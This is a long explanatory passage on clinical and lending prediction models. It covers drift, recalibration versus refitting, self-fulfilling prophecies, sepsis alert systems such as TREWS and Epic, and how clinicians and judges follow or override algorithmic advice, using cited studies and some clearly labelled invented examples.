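Real models drift in a similar way. Davis and colleagues (2017) trained several types of model on 2003 data from US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals to predict acute kidney injury, and tested them on patients admitted up to 2012. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, the AUC stayed near 0.75, but all the models increasingly overestimated risk as the event rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. If nothing else had changed, an intercept shift of −0.23 would have corrected this, lowering a prediction of 30% to 25%. But the patients also became older, and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer, so correcting the intercept may not have been enough.

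The same article describes a larger drift in EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. In 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% between 2001 and 2011, while the actual death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. By 2011, the average prediction was nearly three times the actual death rate. A surgeon might have noticed that results were improving, but could have found the size of this error only by counting deaths.

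### How much to update

Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, compared ways of updating a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They trained the model on 2,853 American patients from 2007 to 2009, then updated it every three months up to 2015, testing each version on the next quarter's patients. Each quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so a lower score is better.

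| Update | Brier score | AUC | Calibration slope (ideal is 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Intercept | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Refit on the latest quarter | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |
| Refit on the latest eight quarters | 0.113 | 0.602 | 0.76 |

Refitting on one quarter did worst because it used about 60 deaths to estimate 15 numbers. Refitting on eight quarters did as well as recalibration, but refitting never did better. The recalibrated models' AUCs differ slightly from the original's because Schnellinger and colleagues pooled all the quarters, each with its own correction.

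These gains are small in absolute terms. Predicting the average risk of 13.2% for every patient would have scored about 0.115, so the original model had become worse than this constant prediction, and the best updates were only slightly better than it. The study also assumes that a hospital knows one-year outcomes as soon as the quarter ends, but in practice each update would come at least a year late.

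Refitting is sometimes better than recalibration, but not always by much. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* updated a model that distinguishes ectopic pregnancies from other early pregnancies. On later patients, the original Brier score was 0.172. Updating the intercept lowered it to 0.165, updating the slope as well lowered it to 0.158, and refitting lowered it to 0.157. A series of statistical tests favoured the refit, although recalibration had achieved nearly all the improvement. Adding a new predictor, the hormone progesterone, and allowing nonlinear effects lowered the score to 0.150.

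A hospital can also wait for evidence of drift before updating a model. In later work, Davis and colleagues monitored a model of kidney injury after cardiac catheterisation for six years and used tests to decide when and how to update it. According to *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, this led to one refit and two recalibrations, and gave better calibration in a comparison that also included the original model and one refitted every year. The tests are less reliable with little data. In the transplant study, a similar procedure that used only the latest quarter chose a full refit five times, and the model's AUC fell to 0.575.

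### Nine years of loans

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared update policies on about 1.35 million loans, 20% of which defaulted. They trained boosted trees on loans issued before 2010 and tested them on loans from each year from 2010 to 2018. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed default rates. Rahman and Tabassum assumed a recalibration costs 1 unit and a refit costs 5.

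| Policy | Average AUC | Average calibration error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Isotonic recalibration every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 9 |
| Refit every year on the previous three years | 0.661 | 0.025 | 45 |
| Update only after signs of drift | 0.641 | 0.032 | 12 |

Yearly recalibration improved calibration almost as much as refitting did, at a fifth of the cost, but it couldn't improve the ranking of borrowers. Refitting raised the AUC by 0.053. Part of this gain may come from having more records, since the original model had only two and a half years of loans.

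The last policy compared each year's loans with recent ones. It did nothing after a small change, recalibrated after a moderate one if calibration was poor, and refitted after a large one. Over nine years it made one refit and two recalibrations, which should cost 7 units at the stated prices. The total of 12 apparently includes the initial training, which is not charged to the no-action policy. Rahman and Tabassum chose the thresholds after seeing the drift in all nine years, so a lender starting in 2010 might have done worse.

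They selected this version because its performance varied little from year to year. A version with one refit and one recalibration had the same AUC, a lower calibration error (0.026) and a cost of 11. Yearly recalibration varied the most of the four policies in the table, though the confidence intervals overlap widely. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that a flexible curve fitted to one year's loans can overreact to noise. Last year's correction may also be wrong when the default rate changes direction.

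### Outcomes that nobody sees

So far the newer records have been a fair guide to what the organisation wants to predict, but records are a poor guide when treatment has changed the outcomes, as it did for the asthma patients whom intensive care kept alive.

Records can also lack outcomes for the people who matter most to the decision. A lender that refuses every applicant above a predicted risk of 30% never learns whether those predictions were right. The loan study covers only approved loans, so its calibration figures don't apply to rejected applicants. The transplant registry has a similar gap. It contains only people who received lungs, and a score based partly on predicted survival helps decide who receives them.

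Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, discuss an extreme case in the care of coma patients. Doctors who predict a poor outcome may withdraw life support, and the patient then dies, so the prediction appears correct. Suppose doctors predict a poor outcome for 100 patients and withdraw life support from 80, all of whom die. Of the 20 who stay on life support, 15 die. The records show a death rate of 95%, but if all 100 had stayed on life support, anywhere from 15 to 95 might have died. More such records would not narrow this range.

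*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. In the example there are only 20 such patients, and doctors may have continued treating them because they looked stronger than the rest.

### Accurate models that cause harm

Even a model that stays accurate after deployment can harm patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital has been treating everyone but wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond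 better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients whom radiotherapy helped.

The figures below are invented. Half of the patients have each kind of tumour, and treatment does not affect the survival of those with slow-growing tumours.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Alive at six months, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
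| Alive at six months, all patients | 50% | 40% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model's AUC improves because the patients it ranked lower now die sooner. Hospital staff who monitored only the AUC would think the deployment had succeeded, although 100 more patients in every 1,000 die within six months. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' simulations, the AUC of a harmful model could rise by more than 0.1 even when the treatment effects were not extreme.

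What a change in AUC means depends on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now:

| Patients treated under the model | Patients treated before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Those with a good predicted outcome | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
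| Those at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The last row covers many preventive treatments. If a hospital uses a model to identify people at high risk of a heart attack and gives them an effective drug, they will have fewer heart attacks and become harder to distinguish from people at low risk. The model's AUC falls because it has helped prevent heart attacks, so withdrawing it for poor performance would be a mistake.

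van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a result about calibration. Suppose a model is well calibrated on past records and, without any adjustment, remains so after deployment. Then for every type of patient, either the treatment did not change or the change had no effect on the outcome. The reason is simple. If a prediction of 40% was right for a group both before and after, the group's outcomes have not changed, so any change in its treatment made no difference. Such a model might help with planning staff numbers, but it hasn't improved anyone's treatment.

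In the radiotherapy example, checking calibration reveals that something has changed, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 20% survive. But if the hospital then recalibrates or refits the model to the new records, the prediction will fall to 20%. The model will then be well calibrated, and the low prediction will seem to justify withholding treatment.

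Expert review of the model wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Oncologists expect fast-growing tumours to shorten survival, so the model matches their expectations as well as being accurate. To catch the problem, they would have to review the *treatment rule* and know which tumours respond to radiotherapy.

The proofs cover a deliberately simple setting in which the model uses one yes/no characteristic, the mix of patients stays the same, and the hospital previously treated everyone or no one. Few hospitals fit this, so the table is poorly suited to routine monitoring. van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend running a randomised trial like the one Cooper and colleagues proposed for the pneumonia models, and building models that predict outcomes under a specified treatment.

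### Refitting after deployment

A model that helps patients also changes the records later used to refit it. Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients with a certain pattern of blood tests would die under usual care. The model predicts a 40% risk for these patients, so staff monitor them more closely and prevent 20 of the 40 deaths. The new records show 20 deaths in 100, so a refitted model predicts a 20% risk. If staff act only on risks above 30%, they stop the extra monitoring, and deaths return to 40 in 100.

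Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this with data from 130,000 intensive-care patients in New York and Boston. They divided the records into ten periods, trained a model to predict deaths in one period and pretended to use it in the next. To represent the model's benefits, they changed the recorded outcome from death to survival for some of the patients whose deaths it had correctly predicted. They then refitted the model to the altered records and set its threshold so that it still predicted 90% of deaths.

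When the model's warnings prevented only 5% of the deaths it predicted, one refit lowered its AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. Its specificity, the share of survivors for whom it correctly gives no warning, fell from 0.44 to 0.27, so false alarms rose from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that in the published version of the study, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one refit, which puts this example at the severe end of the range.

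The damage is surprisingly large for so few prevented deaths, and another assumption may explain part of it. Vaid and colleagues also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly labelled low-risk would die of neglect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die and the model flags 90 of them. If four patients it labelled low-risk also die of neglect, it has flagged only 90 of 104 deaths (87%), and the analyst must lower the threshold to get back to 90%, which adds false alarms. The simulation is good evidence that refitting after deployment can fail, but the size of the loss depends on assumptions that a hospital would need to check.

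Acting on one model's predictions can also make a different model less accurate. In a second simulation, 404 of 1,074 deaths followed a kidney injury. When an earlier model prevented half of the injuries it predicted, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the records, and the specificity of a new model for predicting death fell from 0.63 to 0.54. In a third simulation, staff used two models at the same time, and acting on one model's prediction made the other's out of date. Hospitals can reduce this problem by recalculating predictions whenever a patient's treatment changes.

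Two remedies worked only partly. Vaid and colleagues added an input recording whether staff had acted on a prediction, but the refitted models gave it too much weight and did worse on new patients. Excluding patients whose predictions staff had acted on leaves fewer deaths to learn from. Neither remedy restored the specificity lost in the first simulation. Both also require hospitals to record when staff act on a prediction, which Vaid and colleagues urge them to start doing. Leaving a model unchanged is also risky, because its performance will drift as patients and care change. Girish Nadkarni, who co-wrote the study, argues in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* that models need regular maintenance and that hospitals shouldn't regard them as unreliable.

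### Old records and fresh local data

"Recalibrating to historical data" can mean using old records or the hospital's own recent ones, and the objections apply more strongly to old records. Recalibrating to old records can't account for a later halving of the event rate or for differences between the hospital's patients and those in the original study. Recent local data can correct for both, which is useful for a model developed elsewhere, like the liver-surgery models that Bertsimas and colleagues tested at other centres.

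Recalibration and refitting can use records more than a few months old. In the transplant study, adding as many as seven older quarters of data to the latest quarter hardly affected recalibration and improved the refitted models. Older records become a problem when something important has changed since, such as a treatment or a record system.

New data will still contain an artifact, such as the low death rate among asthmatics, if the practice that caused it continues. They can also reflect the model's influence on care. A hospital can avoid the second problem by running the model silently for a few months and comparing its predictions with outcomes before any clinician sees them. Once clinicians use the model, the group without access in a randomised trial can provide records that the model has affected much less.

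### Which faults experts can find

Clinicians are unlikely to notice that a model's probabilities are wrong if it ranks patients sensibly. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* (2026) describes a thyroid cancer model with an AUC of nearly 0.90 at another centre. Only 61 events occurred there for every 100 it predicted, and its calibration slope was 0.304. Correcting the slope alone would change predictions of 10% and 90% to about 34% and 66%. A doctor who saw the higher prediction for the sicker patient would have no reason to object. Finding this fault, or a slow drift over ten years, requires recorded outcomes.

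Experts have an advantage when the problem is how the records were produced, as in the pneumonia case. Loan officers know which applicants they turned down, and ward staff know whether they have been acting on a model's warnings. Clinicians may also know that a treatment is about to change before the change affects any recorded outcomes.

Experts can also check the direction of effects after a refit. *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* updated a model of heart and lung complications after lung surgery. In the original model, opening the chest (thoracotomy) multiplied the odds of complications by 1.64. In the model refitted to data from Chinese patients, thoracotomy multiplied the odds by 0.40, which would make the more invasive operation look much safer. The refitted model had an AUC of 0.703, compared with 0.695 when only the intercept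 and slope were recalibrated, and the confidence intervals overlapped almost entirely.

The data give little reason to choose between these two versions, and a surgeon would probably object to the revised one. The reversal could be due to chance or to how surgeons chose patients for each operation. Unless someone finds evidence that thoracotomy is safer for these patients, the hospital can use the recalibrated version with almost no loss of measured accuracy. It could also refit the model with a constraint that thoracotomy never lowers the predicted risk.

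## Observations of deployed systems: which predictions are ignored

One argument for expert-aligned models is that clinicians will ignore a model that contradicts what they expect. If so, a slightly less accurate model could do more good, as the calculation of benefit times use showed. Systems that warn of *sepsis*, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, provide better evidence on this than the pneumonia network, which its team rejected before anyone could use or ignore it. Hundreds of American hospitals run sepsis warning systems, and researchers at one group of hospitals counted clinicians' responses to the alerts.

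### Four ways a prediction goes unused

A clinician can leave an alert unopened, open it and do nothing, or read the recommendation and override it. The hospital can also withdraw the system, so that nobody sees its alerts. Only an override clearly shows that someone disagreed with a prediction. A nurse who never opened an alert may have been too busy, and might have left it unopened even if the prediction was perfect.

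The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, puts an icon beside a patient's name in the electronic record. A doctor who clicks on it sees why the system raised the alert and can record whether she thinks the patient has sepsis. In *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021) counted these answers across 469,419 patient visits at five hospitals over two years. They later applied fixed criteria to the records to determine which patients had had sepsis. Some numbers in the table are calculated by subtraction from theirs.

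| Clinician's answer | Patients with sepsis | Patients without sepsis | All alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None recorded | 430 | 2,918 | 3,348 |
| Dismissed the alert | 2,215 | 15,384 | 17,599 |
| Confirmed sepsis | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 |
| Total | 8,033 | 23,558 | 31,591 |

Clinicians responded to 89% of the alerts, though they confirmed only 34% of all alerts. Of the alerts they dismissed, 87% were for patients without sepsis, which is better than the 73% expected if they had dismissed the same number at random. The 87% is probably too high, because the criteria for sepsis depend partly on what clinicians ordered for a suspected infection. If a doctor wrongly dismisses an alert and nobody treats the patient, the case may never be recorded as sepsis.

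The data don't show whether anyone opened the 3,348 unanswered alerts. Some doctors may have seen the icon and treated the patient without recording anything in TREWS. Unanswered alerts were a small part of the problem. Of 9,805 sepsis cases, 4% had an alert that clinicians left unanswered, 23% had one they dismissed, and 18% had no alert.

### Comparing the sepsis systems

The most widely used systems come from Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic record software. It released one sepsis model in 2018 and a revised version in 2022. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the original on 38,455 hospital stays. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the revised version on 227,091 patient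 visits at four health systems. The University of Pennsylvania built its own model, and *Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that model's accuracy. Some of the percentages below are calculated from the published figures.

| System | Sepsis cases it flagged | Patients it flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic, original | 33% | 18% | 12% |
| Epic, revised | 60% | 5–19% | 13–26% |
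| TREWS | 82% | 6.7% | 25% |
| Pennsylvania | 26% | 2% of those without sepsis | – |

The studies define sepsis differently, and the researchers chose the 60% threshold to compare the four health systems. Still, the original Epic model flagged nearly three times the share of patients that TREWS did and found far fewer of the cases. The Pennsylvania model raised few false alarms but missed about three-quarters of cases, so a hospital can't judge a system by its number of alerts alone.

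Response rates are harder to compare. Clinicians answered 89% of TREWS alerts, whereas *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's alerts in 2023. Acknowledging an alert may not mean the same as recording a diagnosis, and the hospitals differed. Henry and colleagues put the usual range for such systems at 6% to 45%. Ginestra and colleagues (2019) studied clinicians' perceptions of the Pennsylvania system's alerts. This is weaker evidence because, as Henry and colleagues point out, perceptions can differ from actual use.

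A high response rate matters only if patients benefit. When clinicians confirmed a TREWS alert within three hours, patients with sepsis got their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner than when clinicians dismissed the alert or didn't answer in time. This comparison can't show that the alert caused the difference. Suppose doctors already suspect sepsis in some flagged patients, confirm those alerts and order antibiotics after one hour. They dismiss the other alerts and order antibiotics after three hours. The first group would then get antibiotics two hours sooner even if the alerts had no effect. Henry and colleagues adjusted for symptoms, severity of illness and workload, but they had no record of whether doctors already suspected sepsis.

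*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* also credits TREWS with fewer deaths from sepsis, in what it calls a trial. A 2025 review, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, describes the TREWS research as a cohort study, so nobody assigned patients to the system at random. Only three of the 11 studies in the review measured what happened to patients or their care after deployment. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under standard care. The Thai trial is better evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but it compared a model with no model, so it can't show which kind of model clinicians will follow.

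For Epic's revised model, the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues did not measure the effect on deaths or other patient outcomes.

### Too many alerts

The original Epic model flagged 6,971 hospital stays. In 183 of them, the patient had sepsis and did not receive timely antibiotics. Answering every alert would therefore have given staff a chance to correct a delay in only about one flagged stay in 38. A clinician who stops opening such alerts may be judging their value correctly, whatever she thinks of the model's reasoning.

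The burden also depends on how the hospital uses the score. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, staff would have to evaluate 15 patients to find one who develops sepsis if the model alerted once per patient, and 109 if they re-evaluated patients every time the score passed the threshold, looking for sepsis in the next four hours. Epic disputed the study. However, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study of two county emergency departments, found that random alerts would have had similar specificity to the model's.

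The University of Michigan paused Epic's sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, which describes the episode, suggests that the new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate. It adds that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are short of time. An expert-aligned model with the same threshold could also have produced too many alerts.

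Better accuracy has reduced the burden but has not eliminated it. Each of the four health systems in the 2026 study first tuned the revised Epic model to its own past records. The last column below gives the number of alerts staff would have to evaluate to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours.

| Health system | AUC | Threshold score | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts per case |
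|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

The revised model had a higher AUC than the original at all four sites. But sepsis is rare, so even an accurate model produces mostly false alarms. Of every 1,000 patients at MetroHealth, about 18 had sepsis, and the model flagged 11 of them. It also flagged 4% of the other 982, or 39 patients, so nearly four out of five flagged patients did not have sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that the revised model produced about 24 false alerts for each true one elsewhere, when each prediction was counted separately. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

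Clinicians using TREWS were 6% less likely to answer a new alert within three hours when the unit had had an unusually high number of alerts in the previous 24 hours. This would lower a response rate of 80% to about 75%. The effect is small, but TREWS raised relatively few alerts, so this is weak evidence about wards where staff receive dozens of false alarms.

### Late alerts and nothing left to do

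An alert can agree completely with a doctor and still be useless because it arrives too late. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test of the Epic model on 77,000 adults. The model's AUC was 0.87 when predictions from the whole hospital stay were included. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the AUC fell to 0.63 for predictions made before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 0.53, barely better than guessing, for those made before they ordered a blood culture.

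The original model used antibiotics as an input. When a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered them, the order could raise the patient's risk score, making it look as if the model had detected the disease. Such a model's predictions match expert judgment because they are partly based on it. They could easily pass a review of whether they look sensible, but a doctor who has already ordered treatment gains nothing from opening the alert.

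The revised model does better on timing. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the 2026 study included only predictions made before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. For the cases it caught, its median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the four health systems.

Clinicians may also reject an alert that comes too early. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who used TREWS at one hospital. These clinicians wanted to check an alert against the patient's symptoms, which they couldn't do before any appeared. After early feedback from clinicians, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ damage before raising an alert. This probably made the alerts easier to believe, but it may have delayed treatment for some patients. The interviews can't show how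 many, because the hospital did not run both versions.

Even a timely alert may leave the clinician with nothing useful to do. Schwartz and colleagues (2022) call for research on how far trust in a system depends on whether clinicians think they can act on its predictions. In the sepsis data, 60% of the patients whom the original Epic model missed still received timely antibiotics, so alerts for them would often have been redundant. Henry and colleagues also tested whether clinicians dismiss alerts because they dislike the treatment that follows. Confirming sepsis can commit a doctor to giving large volumes of fluid, which is risky for patients with heart failure or kidney disease. Clinicians dismissed slightly more alerts for such patients, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

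### Conflict with clinical judgment

To test whether clinicians ignore predictions that contradict their expectations, Henry and colleagues looked at sepsis patients who had at most one of three usual signs, which are an abnormal temperature, an abnormal white blood cell count and high blood lactate. A doctor would have less reason to expect sepsis in these patients. The table compares how often clinicians answered an alert within three hours with how often they dismissed an alert they had answered. A ratio above 1 means the factor made the response more likely, after adjustment for the other factors.

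| Factor | Answering the alert | Dismissing a correct alert |
|---|---|---|
| Usual signs of sepsis absent | 0.99 | 1.28 |
| Patient severely ill | 0.97 | 1.46 |
| Patient over 70 | 1.06 | 0.69 |
| Alert between 3 p.m. and 11 p.m. | 0.98 | 1.20 |

Clinicians were just as likely to answer the alert when signs were missing, so they did not ignore surprising predictions in that sense, but they were more likely to dismiss them. The ratio of 1.28 would raise a 27% chance of dismissal to about 35%. All these patients met the later criteria for sepsis and received a substantial course of antibiotics, so many of the dismissals were probably mistakes.

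This evidence moderately supports the claim, but it has the important weakness that the effect appears only after the analysis adjusts for differences in age, severity and working conditions. The result therefore depends on whether that adjustment is right. Before adjustment, the ratio for missing signs was 1.01, meaning that clinicians dismissed these alerts about as often as others. The time of day mattered almost as much as missing signs, and a doctor's workplace may have mattered more. Before adjustment, emergency doctors dismissed correct alerts only 0.39 times as often as doctors on other units.

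Clinicians also often disagree with only part of a recommendation. Sivaraman, Bukowski and Kahn (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, gave 24 intensive-care clinicians treatment recommendations for real sepsis cases. Some ignored the advice and others trusted it, but many followed one part while rejecting or delaying another, which the researchers call negotiation. A clinician might give the recommended fluids but wait an hour before starting a drug. Recording that decision only as "accepted" or "overridden" would be inaccurate. Explanations generally increased the clinicians' confidence in the system, but how closely they followed particular recommendations still varied, so surveying their confidence is a poor substitute for recording what they did.

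In all these cases, clinicians disagreed with a prediction or recommendation for an individual patient. A flaw in a model's general behaviour, such as the asthma pattern, can go unnoticed in individual alerts, as in SHAP plots. It can therefore harm patients without leading anyone to ignore the model.

### Why high use does not show that alignment worked

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* concludes that working with clinicians from the outset was probably a major reason TREWS had better results than Epic's system. The article acknowledges that the two systems also differed in their training data, their definition of sepsis, their hospitals and the support that staff received. TREWS was also more accurate, and clinicians have good reason to open alerts that are more often right.

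The way the hospitals introduced TREWS could also explain its high use. A team that included local clinicians explained it to staff and recruited colleagues to promote it. The system marked patients with an icon instead of interrupting doctors with a pop-up, and the team monitored responses in weekly emails. A hospital could do the same for a history-best model. Two of the researchers and their university can earn revenue through a licence with Bayesian Health, a company in this field, which is a reason to seek independent confirmation of the results.

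The interviews make it less likely that clinicians used TREWS because they agreed with how it worked. Most could not say how it differed from the simpler rule-based system it replaced, and some wrongly believed it only checked measurements against fixed limits. They said understanding its logic in a given case would not change their decisions. They trusted it because they had watched it perform, colleagues had recommended it, or they knew researchers had validated it. Agreement may still have mattered indirectly, since an alert that matches what a doctor sees at the bedside builds trust, but a history-best model could produce many of the same alerts.

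Clinicians' use of TREWS also varied, even though all five hospitals ran it with identical model parameters. Emergency staff were 22% more likely than others to answer an alert promptly. Clinicians who had answered an alert in the past month were also 22% more likely to answer a new one. Experience with the system may have increased their trust, or those who liked it may have kept using it.

Another explanation is that people prefer a system they can influence. Earlier research had found that people often abandon an algorithm once they learn that it makes mistakes, even when it forecasts better than they do. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three studies in which participants chose between their own forecasts and an imperfect algorithm's, and were paid according to performance. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they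 could modify its forecasts, even slightly, and they performed better as a result.

The TREWS clinicians likewise valued being able to ask about the design and adjust how sensitive the alerts were. A hospital might therefore increase use of a history-best model by giving staff some control over it, even if the model doesn't match their expectations. However, the forecasting studies took place outside hospitals, so adjustments could not harm a patient. They also show only that participants who could modify the algorithm's forecasts did better than those who more often relied on themselves, not that the modified forecasts were better than the algorithm's own.

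None of these studies randomly assigned clinicians to an expert-aligned model or a history-best model of equal accuracy. A useful trial would also vary whether staff helped to introduce the model. Suppose it found these invented shares of recommendations followed:

| Model | Staff helped to introduce it | Staff had no part in it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-aligned | 80% | 50% |
| History-best | 77% | 47% |

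If someone compared only an expert-aligned model that staff had helped introduce with a history-best model introduced without consultation, they would see a gap of 33 percentage points, of which alignment would account for three.

Alignment can also have only a limited effect on use when two models make nearly the same predictions. If the models agree for 95% of patients and clinicians respond only to the predictions they see, the share of predictions they follow, like the error rate, can differ by at most five percentage points. A larger gap, such as the rise from 40% to 50% in the earlier example, would require clinicians to trust or distrust a model as a whole, perhaps because someone had told them how it works. A trial should therefore record what clinicians know about each model and report separately on the patients for whom the models disagree.

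### What overrides do

Overrides can improve decisions, but only if people pick the right cases. Suppose an algorithm makes yes/no decisions and gets 20% of them wrong. A person who overrides 100 of its decisions at random corrects about 20 mistakes and creates about 80. To break even, she has to pick cases in which the algorithm is wrong half the time, which is two and a half times its usual error rate.

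People can make better decisions by departing from an algorithm's score when they have information that the algorithm lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied a system that helps child-welfare staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect need a closer look. A fault caused the system to miscalculate some inputs about families' earlier contact with child-welfare services. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, staff could find the correct information in the county's records and take it into account, which led to better-informed decisions. This is good evidence for letting staff depart from a score. But because they could look up the correct information, the case doesn't show that people's general expectations about risk are better than a model's.

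Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. They found that 90% of the judges were less accurate than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm in accuracy and fairness. The researchers had to estimate these results indirectly, because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have committed an offence if released.

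If a hospital's clinicians resembled these judges, letting all of them override its model freely would reduce accuracy, but forbidding all overrides would block the correct ones. The hospital would do best to find out whose overrides are usually right. Doctors may be better than judges at knowing when to override, because they often learn within days whether a patient had sepsis, while a judge never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. The TREWS dismissals, which were right more often than chance, are consistent with this.

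The break-even rule requires experts to be right more than half the time when choosing a model, and the judges' overrides are a reason not to assume that they are. But overriding one decision is different from objecting to a pattern. A clinician who explains that intensive care keeps asthmatics alive draws on knowledge that applies to thousands of patients, and colleagues can check it. A judge's impression of a defendant is harder to check and may rest on details that don't predict anything.

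Judges' use of an algorithm also changes with their incentives. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that just before the vote, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little. The judges' greater use of the recommendations therefore did not show that they had come to agree with the algorithm, and it had no clear public benefit.

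### When clinicians follow wrong advice

Making a model more agreeable could also lead people to follow it when it is wrong. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* distinguishes errors of *commission*, in which someone acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, from errors of *omission*, in which someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. TREWS raised no alert for 1,772 patients with sepsis, and a doctor who had come to rely on the system might have been slower to notice them. Several of the clinicians Henry and colleagues interviewed worried that their peers would stop assessing patients for themselves.

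Some of the TREWS confirmations may also have been errors of commission. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 5,256 patients who did not meet the later criteria, about half of all confirmations. Some of these patients may have had sepsis that the criteria missed, and doctors might have made the same diagnosis without an alert. Others may have received antibiotics they did not need. Henry and colleagues could not measure this, so some of the responses counted in the high response rate could have harmed patients.

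Recommendations can change decisions. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that the advice changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. Perhaps a judge who follows it expects less blame if the defendant commits a crime. A doctor could have a similar reason to follow a model that her hospital endorses, and might follow it more readily if its advice also looks medically sensible.

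Clinicians may find an expert-aligned model's mistakes particularly hard to catch, because they are more likely to be mistakes the clinicians would make themselves. In an invented example, two models each give 1,000 recommendations, 900 right and 100 wrong. Clinicians find the history-best model's advice odd more often, so they override 60 of its wrong recommendations but also 135 of its right ones. They override only 20 wrong and 45 right recommendations from the expert-aligned model.

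| Model | Right advice overridden | Wrong advice followed | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-best | 135 | 40 | 175 |
| Expert-aligned | 45 | 80 | 125 |

The expert-aligned model leads to fewer mistakes in total but twice as many cases in which clinicians follow wrong advice. If following wrong advice does more than 2.25 times as much harm as overriding right advice, the history-best model is safer (at 2.25, the two models do equal harm: 40 × 2.25 + 135 = 80 × 2.25 + 45). For sepsis, the relative harm of the two mistakes depends on what the advice was, because missing a case can be fatal, while an unnecessary course of antibiotics usually does less damage.

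A hospital that reviews only overrides will miss errors on which clinicians and the model agreed. It should also check a random sample of cases in which clinicians followed the model's advice or the model raised no alert. This sample should be larger for an expert-aligned model, since fewer of its mistakes will show up as disagreements.
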